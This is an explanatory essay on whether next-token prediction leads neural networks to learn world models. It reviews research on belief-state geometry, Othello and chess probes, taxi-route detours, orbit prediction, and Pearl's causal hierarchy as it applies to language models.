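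The fractal is the set of values that the correct probabilities take, so any system that encodes those probabilities accurately and linearly will reproduce it. The main finding is therefore that this network encodes them, and the fractal's striking shape adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

In Mess3, different beliefs tend to imply different next-token predictions, so the network could have been representing only its predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction, like "10" and "01" in the example above. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs (an R² of 0.95), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions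 (0.31). The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the regression had picked out the directions in the activations that fit them best, but it is still good evidence that the network retained information it didn't need to predict the next token. The researchers could recover this information only by combining the activations of all the layers. The last layer, which has to produce only the next prediction, had lost much of it.

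These networks had no post-training, so next-token prediction produced the result. The result also bears on Bender's argument that a model trained on form alone has no access to anything beyond form. Shai's network was trained only on strings of tokens, yet it learned to track the states of the process that generated them. But those states are only positions in a random process and have no meaning, so someone who holds Bender's view could accept the result and change little of that view.

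Finding the beliefs in the activations does not show how the network computes them. Bayesian updating processes tokens in order, whereas an attention layer processes all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads carry out a parallel, partial version of the Bayesian update. By adding this architectural constraint to the equations for the ideal update, they could predict the attention patterns and the geometry of the activations in detail.

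When a process has parts, a network may track them separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on tokens that each combined the outputs of five small processes, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten and loses no accuracy if the processes are independent once the tokens are known. The trained network ended up using about ten. When the researchers made the processes interact, so that separate tracking did lose some accuracy, the network still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions only gradually.

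This matters for language, where the number of possible states would far exceed the number of activations at any position. A network that can't represent every state separately may well treat the world as loosely connected parts. In that respect, a slightly worse predictor may look more like a world model than an ideal predictor would.

### Why not a lookup table?

Mathematically, an ideal predictor must distinguish between pasts that have different futures. A lookup table with a separate entry for every possible past would do this trivially, and it would have the lowest possible loss if its entries were correct. Few people would call such a table a world model, so the argument must need something more than this requirement.

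The argument needs a limit on size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token contexts, while the largest training sets have about $10^{13}$ tokens. Most contexts a model encounters are therefore new, and a lookup table would have no entry for them. To predict well in these contexts, a model has to treat new pasts like old ones that had similar futures. The belief state is the most compact way to do this without losing accuracy, because it merges exactly those pasts that have the same distribution of futures.

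In the small experiments, a lookup table might have been feasible, since three tokens form only 59,049 strings of length ten. Yet the network arranged its inputs by what they implied about the hidden state. Prediction alone did not require this arrangement. For the process with two random bits, Shai and colleagues cite a network with hand-chosen weights that predicts perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement reflects what gradient descent tends to find, at least on problems of this size.

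For language, the serious alternative to a world model is a large collection of partial rules, not a lookup table or a perfect Bayesian observer. Each rule works in many contexts and fails in some. A model could get a fairly low loss with such rules, and no theorem about ideal predictors excludes this. Experiments on board games and navigation test this possibility more directly.

### From invented processes to language

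English is far more complex than a system with three hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, and researchers have since tried to close the gap in several ways.

In *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context* (2026), Balcells and colleagues gave open language models a long stream of tokens from an invented hidden Markov model that they had never seen. According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the procedure, the correct beliefs become readable from a model's activations with a linear probe as it reads the stream, including the parts that matter only for later tokens. Changing the activations along the directions the probe finds also changes the model's predictions, so the model uses this information. This goes well beyond Shai's original result because these models were not trained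 on the process. But the streams are artificial, and models may not treat ordinary prose in the same way.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, took the opposite approach and hid an invented process inside prose. Gemma-2-2B, a base model with 2 billion weights, wrote 400,000 short documents. While the model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching direction about every twenty tokens. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each switch went to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer from scratch on the documents alone.

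A probe on this second network's activations recovered the ideal beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the right direction 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the teacher's probabilities. The network had to infer the direction from very weak evidence, between 0.05 and 0.1 nats per token. The text is only "natural-looking". For example, one sample cites a remark about a video game by someone called "L3 urea".

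Much of this success came from recognising the current direction in the recent words. A control network, trained on documents where the direction could switch to any other, scored 0.41 on the same test, so learning the order of the ring added only about 0.08. The network's average activations for each of the eight directions gave better evidence that it had learned this order. Jerpelea fitted a circle to them under all 2,520 possible ring orders, and the true order fitted best. In the control networks, the true order fitted about as well as the average order. A world model has to capture how states change as well as which one holds now, and this network seems to have learned some of both.

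Unlike these two experiments, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looks for hidden variables that natural text already has. It searches Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was not true of any of the three randomly assembled groups. One of the five appears to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. Steering the model towards the first-person or third-person corner often changed the text accordingly, but steering towards the second-person corner did not work. Levinson rightly calls the findings preliminary, because some of the random groups also scored fairly well on steering.

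There is also a theorem for language-like data. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. They prove that a next-token predictor's representations are approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. The proof assumes that the text almost completely reveals its concepts, and that training has enough data, an expressive enough network and successful optimisation. It therefore assumes that training comes close to the ideal, which is what is in doubt. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of why linear probes work so often than as evidence that any particular model has come close to the ideal.

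### Belief states after post-training

Post-training may reward only some of the distinctions a model had to learn for prediction. Li and colleagues studied what happens to the others. They built processes with two hidden variables, pretrained small transformers on their output until the loss was almost exactly the minimum, and then rewarded the models for answers that depended on only one of the variables.

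The networks rarely lost the unrewarded variable. In one typical case, the researchers fine-tuned a network on example answers that ignored it. Where the variable affected the next token, a probe could still read it with 98% of the original score, but its influence on the network's answers fell to 15% of its original level. With reinforcement learning, the network earned the same reward and the variable kept its full influence when training included a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model's probabilities. Training erased information completely only after 50,000 steps with heavy weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, and only when neither the reward nor the next token depended on that information.

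They found a similar pattern in three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with up to 4 billion weights. When these models read streams from invented processes, post-training changed the best probe score for the beliefs by at most 0.05. The base models could already track hidden states, and post-training neither created nor removed this ability. Post-training can change whether a model acts on what it tracks, so a chatbot that ignores some feature of a situation may still represent it. According to Li and colleagues, most current recipes for reinforcement learning leave out the penalty that would preserve the old influence. Nobody has measured how large these effects are when developers post-train models on ordinary tasks.

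### Whether the text reflects the world or its writers

People wrote most of the training text, so the model with the lowest loss will predict any mistake that nearly all of them share. In Dalla Riva's framework, no amount of training on text can distinguish two states of the world that give the same probabilities for text in every context. For example, an undiscovered moon of Neptune has not affected anything anyone has written.

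Models pick up the structure of human thought. Goodfire's *Stories in Space* analysed Llama 3.1 8B as it continued short stories, and found that its activations arranged six basic emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, much as psychologists do on the basis of human judgments. Goodfire's explanation is that emotional humans wrote the training text. It is hard to say whether the model has copied people's theory of emotions or modelled the emotions themselves, because emotions are part of people, whereas copying people's theory of moons is clearly different from modelling moons.

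The objection is right that "whatever produced the text" usually means a person, but some training text doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Ray, Riechers and Shai note in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* that the corpus also includes the output of machines and data-collection devices. A weather station's log, for example, depends on the temperature.

People's beliefs also have causes. Suppose ten witnesses describe the same car crash and a model has to predict what an eleventh will write. The accounts agree mainly because of what happened on the road, so an estimate of what happened is a good basis for the prediction. An error that only one witness made won't help much in predicting the next account, but an error they all share, perhaps because they read the same newspaper report, will help as much as the truth would.

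To predict the eleventh account well, a model also has to infer what kind of witness is writing. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of sources and found a separate component for each source in its activations, which grew or shrank with the evidence for that source in the text so far. Their research group, Simplex (2025), describes learning from context in general as inferring both which source is active and what state it is in. For human text, the source includes the writer's beliefs. Given a flat-earther's pamphlet, a predictor should assign a higher probability to claims about the earth's edge, then lower it when the next document is a pilot's flight plan.

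A model could predict the two documents using separate sets of expectations, or using one account of the earth plus a record of who disagrees with it. The single account takes less space if many kinds of writer refer to the same facts, and the experiments with five processes suggest that training favours saving space in this way. But both versions could predict equally well, so a low loss alone is not enough to tell which one a model has.

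## Whether trained models contain world models

To find out what networks represent, researchers have trained them on small worlds whose rules are known exactly, such as board games and street maps, and compared what the networks learned with the truth. Some report that the networks contain a model of the world, and others report that they don't. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "world model" to mean different things.

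### Four standards

Researchers have held networks to at least four standards:

- The state of the world is readable, meaning that a simple probe can recover it from the activations.
- The network uses that state. If researchers change it inside the network, the predictions change to match.
- The transitions are right. The network's predictions follow the rules by which one state leads to another, and two histories that end in the same state get the same predictions.
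- The state guides new learning. When the network learns a new task from a few examples, it generalises in line with the state of the world.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a formal definition built on the first two. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns the living room $w$ into an image $\alpha(w)$, and the first part of its network, $f$, turns the image into activations. The network contains a world model if some readout $g$ satisfies

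$$g(f(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified version of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, because a complicated enough readout could find almost anything in almost any activations. It also should not be possible to read the position from the image with an equally simple function, or the network would get credit for work that the camera did. For the network to use this model, the robot's movements have to depend on the position it represents.

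This definition deliberately leaves out behaviour, so correct predictions alone do not make a lookup table a world model. Li and his co-authors also leave out the effects of actions, which are central to world models in reinforcement learning. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) gives the usual definition from that field, in which a world model has states, actions and a function that predicts the next state, and an agent plans by running the function forward. Dubois adds, correctly, that every language model fits this format if the state is the text so far and the only action is to append a token. A program that typed random letters would also fit it.

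### The Othello board

Li had earlier led the best-known experiment on the subject, which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs as well as their positions.

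Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, such as D6 or A4, with no information about the board's layout, the players' colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

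They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes, with one hidden layer, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations, starting at the fourth layer, until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. No game in the training data led to such a board, so the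 network must have computed the legal moves from something that functions like a board.

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The same black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer could flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors, or erase one, with 0.02. As with line counting in Claude, the researchers had first looked for a quantity that the network did not represent cleanly.

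Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) replicated the basic result with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The network in the original experiment was trained only on prediction, so later training cannot explain its representation of the board. That network also shows that a model can have a world model without having a goal. It predicts random legal moves for both sides, and nothing suggests that it represents winning as an outcome to bring about.

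### Many local rules

It is hard for a transformer to follow an Othello transcript as a person would, by keeping a board in mind and updating it after every move. The finished board appears only in the later layers, and the early layers at the next position have no access to it. Updating the board one move at a time would therefore take roughly one layer per move, up to sixty, and this network has eight.

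In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen and three co-authors looked for what the network does instead. Their best guess is that it combines many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. According to one rule, if a disc was just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the error.

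The network seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and the researchers found individual neurons in three layers that detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on. Karvonen and his co-authors could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm.

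The board remains readable and usable however the network computes it, and the rules are a hypothesis about that computation, so they don't show that the network lacks a world model. One reader of the report also doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. The rules do call the network's reliability into question, because a large collection of local rules may have gaps in rare positions, whereas a program of a few dozen lines that applied the game's real rules would never predict an illegal move.

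*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) suggests where those gaps will be. The researchers trained single networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Each network used almost the same internal board for both games, and a probe trained on one game could be used to alter predictions in the other nearly as well as a probe trained on that second game. In the last layer, the more often the two sets of rules gave a square different contents, the more its representation differed between the games (R² = 0.95).

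In another variant, trapped discs disappear from the board. Almost no long sequence of moves from this game is also legal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random games of the variant, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19 to be legal in both games at the tenth move, and at most one after the twelfth. On sequences legal in both games, a probe could read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, although the network tracked the variant's board well in most of the variant's games. Tracking both boards at once would almost never have improved a prediction, so training put little pressure on the network to learn to do so. This fits Dalla Riva's calculation of how much merging two states worsens predictions.

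Another version of the game kept the ordinary rules but gave every square another square's name. The network's internal representations of the board in the two versions looked unrelated, but a single rotation per layer aligned them almost exactly (a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions). The network had learned a structure that did not depend on the squares' names.

### Taxi routes and detours

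In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued that predicting legal moves is poor evidence of a world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but its choice would be legal in more than 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

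They proposed two better tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The second checks whether the model's predictions distinguish two histories that lead to different states, since some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and another on random walks. The network trained on exact shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. In the detour tests, they replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

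| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Same continuations allowed after histories that reach the same state | Valid routes with 1% detours | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

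They also tried to reconstruct the map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random walks included streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at this network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

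The test that compares histories reaching the same state is very strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so the network could fail because it gives a turn 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. It is also odd to expect a network trained on shortest routes to predict which turns are legal. If no shortest route takes a certain legal turn, a perfect predictor of those routes would give that turn a probability of zero without being wrong about the streets.

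The detour results are harder to explain away. A 1% chance of a detour at each turn ruined about a third of the routes from the network trained on exact shortest paths, whose training data contained no recoveries from wrong turns. Random walks contain far more varied turns, and the network trained on them was barely affected until most of its turns were detours. In Othello, the strongest evidence for a world model comes from the network trained on random games, which did well on the tests and coped with detours. The network trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as detours were introduced.

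### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets has learned why they move. They trained a transformer to predict positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999). Then they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its answers. The true law, for a sun and planet of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, is

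$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is a striking failure, but it is less clear what the network failed to do. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that has seen enough of an orbit can continue the ellipse without calculating a force. The force also depends on the planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from its orbit, so part of the answer was missing from the training data. But the missing mass information would not explain why the dependence on distance disappeared.

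In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the positions were tokenized. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training histories, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of force. These networks predicted numbers rather than tokens, so the result shows that a transformer can learn a Newtonian representation, but not that ordinary next-token training will produce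 one.

Vafa's group also tested how pretraining affects learning new tasks in Othello. They gave every board a random label, fine-tuned networks on small sets of labelled games, and checked whether different move sequences that reached the same board got the same label. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, no better than one without pretraining (0.71). Pretraining did raise the scores of four other kinds of network.

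The networks tended to err by treating two different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, many of its wrong boards had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Only the legal moves matter for the current prediction, but pretraining also rewards distinguishing such boards, since they often allow different moves later. The Othello probes show that the networks contain the information needed to distinguish them, but the fine-tuning result suggests that the networks don't rely on it much when they have to learn something new.

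*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how gradient descent works. According to its analysis, the next-token loss mainly pulls together the representations of histories that have the same next token, and does much less for histories that differ in the next token but agree further ahead. In tests on street networks, a next-token predictor's representations of histories that agreed two tokens ahead were no more alike than those of random pairs. They were clearly more alike in a model also trained to predict the token after next.

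However, Zhong's group measured only the final layer, where Shai's network had also lost much of this information, so the comparison probably makes next-token training look worse than it is. Predicting further ahead also introduced an error. A small model trained to predict two tokens ahead on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in its data.

### Chess against an adversary

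In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for rare failures that average performance can hide. They trained 24 chess models, and those trained on the most data played legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. Then an adversary played white against each model and always chose the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

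No model was sound, meaning that none always replied with a legal move. The adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The figure was just under 40% for a model trained on 16 million human games, which seems to contradict the finding that random data produce better world models. But it rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity began each game with 60 random moves. The model had seemed more reliable mainly because it kept the game in positions similar to those in its training data.

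A game counts as a failure here if the model makes even one illegal move, a standard few people could meet while playing blindfold. More training data also helped. Against an opponent that moved at random, next-token models made at least one illegal move in 95% of games after training on 500,000 random games, 85% after 2 million and 67% after 10 million.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that chose moves to make the board read by the probe as inaccurate as possible, but it was not very effective at provoking illegal replies. When it did provoke one, the reply was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the network's activations represented the board more accurately than its move suggested. They conclude that in most of these models the probe's board has no causal role in the prediction. That may go too far, because they read the board only from the last layer, where little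 computation remains except choosing a token, whereas Li's edits in Othello began halfway through the network.

### Language models

The best-known evidence from ordinary language models concerns space and time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 models as the models processed the names of places, people and events. The probes could recover where a place is and when a person lived or an event happened.

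Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn against reading too much into such findings. Simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough map, since texts about Lyon mention Paris more often than Osaka. A language model might represent little more than these associations. It would still have learned something in training, but the finding is little evidence that it has learned how states change, because Lyon's latitude stays fixed throughout a story, unlike an Othello board, which changes with every move.

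Tracking characters and objects is more like tracking the board. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested language models on descriptions of boxes whose contents change, and found that models trained purely on text failed entirely, even with 175 billion weights. GPT-3.5, which had extra training on code, was the first to succeed. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) has since reported this ability in far smaller models, using natural stories. The contrast suggests that the boxes task underestimated what text alone can teach, although the two tests differ in other ways.

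The same paper cites work on a simple version of the task with no changes of state. Researchers found that base models already had the mechanism for tracking entities after pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. This fits the results on Qwen models in the previous section, where post-training left the ability to track hidden states almost unchanged.

On the other side, Vafa's 2024 study also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The study also checked whether a model accepted the same further statements after two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, as it should. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53. All of these models are now old. At least several,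 including GPT-4, had been through post-training, so we cannot infer from the scores what pretraining alone produced.

Poor planning might also reveal weaknesses in a model's representation of the world. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language agents' plans get substantially worse as tasks become more complex, and investigates whether the agent first loses track of the state of its environment. If so, planning failures would be partly failures of the world model. But a plan can also fail because the agent searches badly or misunderstands the aim, so poor planning is not by itself evidence that a model lacks a representation of the world.

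There is strong evidence that language models have readable representations of some parts of the world. There is less evidence that they consistently apply the right transitions. The clearest tests of whether a world model guides new learning come from small networks trained on a single kind of data.

### Whether the gaps refute the argument from prediction

Most of the gaps found so far involve distinctions that rarely affected the training loss. The shortest-route networks had no detours in their training data, and the chess models did worst in positions unlike those in their training games. A network trained on limited data should have gaps like these even if the argument from prediction is correct.

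This reply could excuse any failure, because a defender can always say that the missing knowledge would not have lowered the loss enough. To be testable, the argument has to predict in advance which distinctions a network will lose. *MetaOthello* comes closest to such a test, because its rules let researchers calculate how often each distinction matters, and the network's representations followed that calculation closely. A network that predicted almost perfectly but had lost distinctions that often mattered would be strong evidence against the argument.

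The random-walk network is the hardest case to explain, because it trained on 91 million varied walks and yet half the time failed to treat histories that reached the same state alike. Perhaps the differences in probability were too small to raise its loss much. The score is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't measure the size of those differences. Measuring how much loss the inconsistencies cause would help settle the question.

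The orbit experiment counts against Sutskever's stronger claim that good prediction means understanding the underlying reality. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning anything like a law of gravity, because continuing the orbits did not require one. Language models, however, train on physics textbooks as well as descriptions of events. To predict a worked example about gravity, a model has to get the force right, so learning the law can lower the loss.

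## Whether text prediction teaches cause and effect

A network can predict the planets' orbits without knowing the law of gravity as long as nothing disturbs the planets, but it needs causal knowledge to predict what would happen if someone doubled the sun's mass. Language models often answer such questions correctly, even though a well-known argument implies that nobody could learn the answers from observation alone.

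### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. The first, association, concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen if someone changed something. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if something had gone differently, given what actually happened. Pearl writes do(*X*) for an intervention that sets *X* regardless of its usual causes.

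Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because rich countries have more of both. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, turn this into an example with three fair coins. In effect, the first coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads and has many laureates if the third does, while a poor country has little of either. Among 800 such countries, we would expect these numbers:

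| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Much chocolate | 100 | 100 |
| Little chocolate | 100 | 500 |

Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, compared with one in six of the others. If every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter of them would have many laureates, the same share as before, because chocolate has no effect on the first or third coin. So the probability of many laureates is 1/2 given that we see much chocolate, but 1/4 given do(much chocolate). The counterfactual is that a country with much chocolate and many laureates would have had just as many laureates if it had eaten less chocolate.

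Exactly the same table could come from a world in which chocolate really does help. In that world, a random quarter of the countries eat a lot of it, which gives them a 1/2 chance of having many laureates, while the rest have a 1/6 chance. Here, though, making every country eat a lot of chocolate would raise the share with many laureates to a half. We could never tell from more data of the same kind which world we were in. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data almost always leave some questions about interventions unanswered unless we make further assumptions.

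Pearl concluded that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can learn only associations, whatever that property is. The next-token loss is a property of observed data, so if Pearl is right, pretraining cannot teach a model what interventions do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute Pearl's conclusion in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

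### Experiments reported in text

Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a model receives passively can still record interventions. A clinical trial is still an experiment when someone only reads about it. The web has many reports of people changing something and seeing what happened, both in scientific articles and in forum posts where a programmer edits one line and the error goes away.

Suppose the training text includes a report of a trial that gave chocolate to randomly chosen countries. A good predictor should predict a reported result of about a quarter of those countries having many laureates in the first world, and about half in the second. The description of an intervention and the words that follow it are associated within the text, but those words carry information about an intervention in the world. Pearl's argument still applies to any question that no reported experiment bears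 on.

Generating text adds a further complication, because the model's own output becomes part of what it reads. Suppose doctors prescribe a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill. A model trained on their notes will correctly treat the prescription as a sign of severe illness. If the model writes the prescription itself, the prescription is no longer evidence about the patient, but the model may continue the text as if the patient were very ill. Lampinen and colleagues discuss work by Pedro Ortega and others on this kind of error. Ortega's group proposed a training method to correct it, but the method requires access to an expert during training, not just a fixed body of text.

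### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen's group asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. They built artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and new causal links in every round. The player gets five turns to set variables and watch the effects, then has to make one particular variable as high as possible. An expert program played many rounds, and a transformer learned to predict the expert's actions without acting itself.

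In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the transformer in worlds where changing D was the best way to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones much more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the transformer correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen the expert test. It had to experiment in each new world because watching alone was not enough.

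Explanations in words could make up for information missing from the data. In another game, the winning object during training was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so nothing in the outcomes showed which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned either only shape or only texture. When the researchers later separated the features, these networks chose the object that was odd in the feature their explanations had mentioned. This matters for language models because the text they learn from contains many explanations.

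The group also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, on a written version of the game. One of three features determined which object won, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature it was. In the prompt's four worked rounds, the deciding feature was always one of the same two, and in the test, it was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the worked rounds included explanations or reasoning. Because Chinchilla had no post-training, its success is direct evidence that pretraining can teach a model to use the results of experiments.

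The evidence is narrow, however. Chinchilla chose its actions from a list, and the researchers picked the worked rounds that gave the best performance on the first two features. The small transformers learned from an expert that tested every relevant variable and then acted almost perfectly. Most people who write about their experiments on the web do neither. The artificial worlds also had few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with active training to develop more robust strategies.

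### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues also think that language models pick up causal facts from text, but they are more sceptical that the models understand those facts. Someone could work out from measurements taken on mountains that altitude lowers temperature, or could read it on Wikipedia. In their view, only the first could arguably count as understanding. They conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which answer a causal question correctly only if the fact appeared in their training data and giving that answer minimises the training loss.

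To prove this, they would have to identify where the facts in the training data came from and show that the model's answers minimized the loss. They consider that infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested how well models answer causal questions. One set had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, a model called Luminous 50%, and OPT, a base model from Meta, 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. OPT often repeated the question, as base models sometimes do, so its score is poor evidence of what it knew. GPT-4 got everything right, but an earlier version of the paper was public before GPT-4 was trained, so the model may have seen some of the questions.

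Another set of questions was about invented things called "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. The answers presumably weren't on any website. Applying a general rule to new words seems to be reasoning rather than reciting a fact, even if, as a defender of the conjecture could say, GPT-4 learned from text that causes form chains. However, these questions only require following the word "causes" from one statement to the next, which would not help with interpreting the chocolate table. GPT-4 had also been through post-training.

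The results from Lampinen's small worlds are harder to describe as recitation, since no training record contained a link from D to E. They show that passive learners can do more than repeat causal facts, but not how often language models do so.

### Words that make a difference

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that pretraining itself resembles experimentation. The philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one. If the outcomes differ, that one respect made the difference. People use this method when they flip the switches in an unfamiliar room one at a time to find out which light each one controls.

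Pietsch thinks that gradient descent gradually does something similar with words. The next word after "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" is "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the answer to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" doesn't change it. A model that gets these differences wrong has a higher loss. This would help explain why developers want varied training text and usually delete repeated passages, since repetition adds little information about which words matter.

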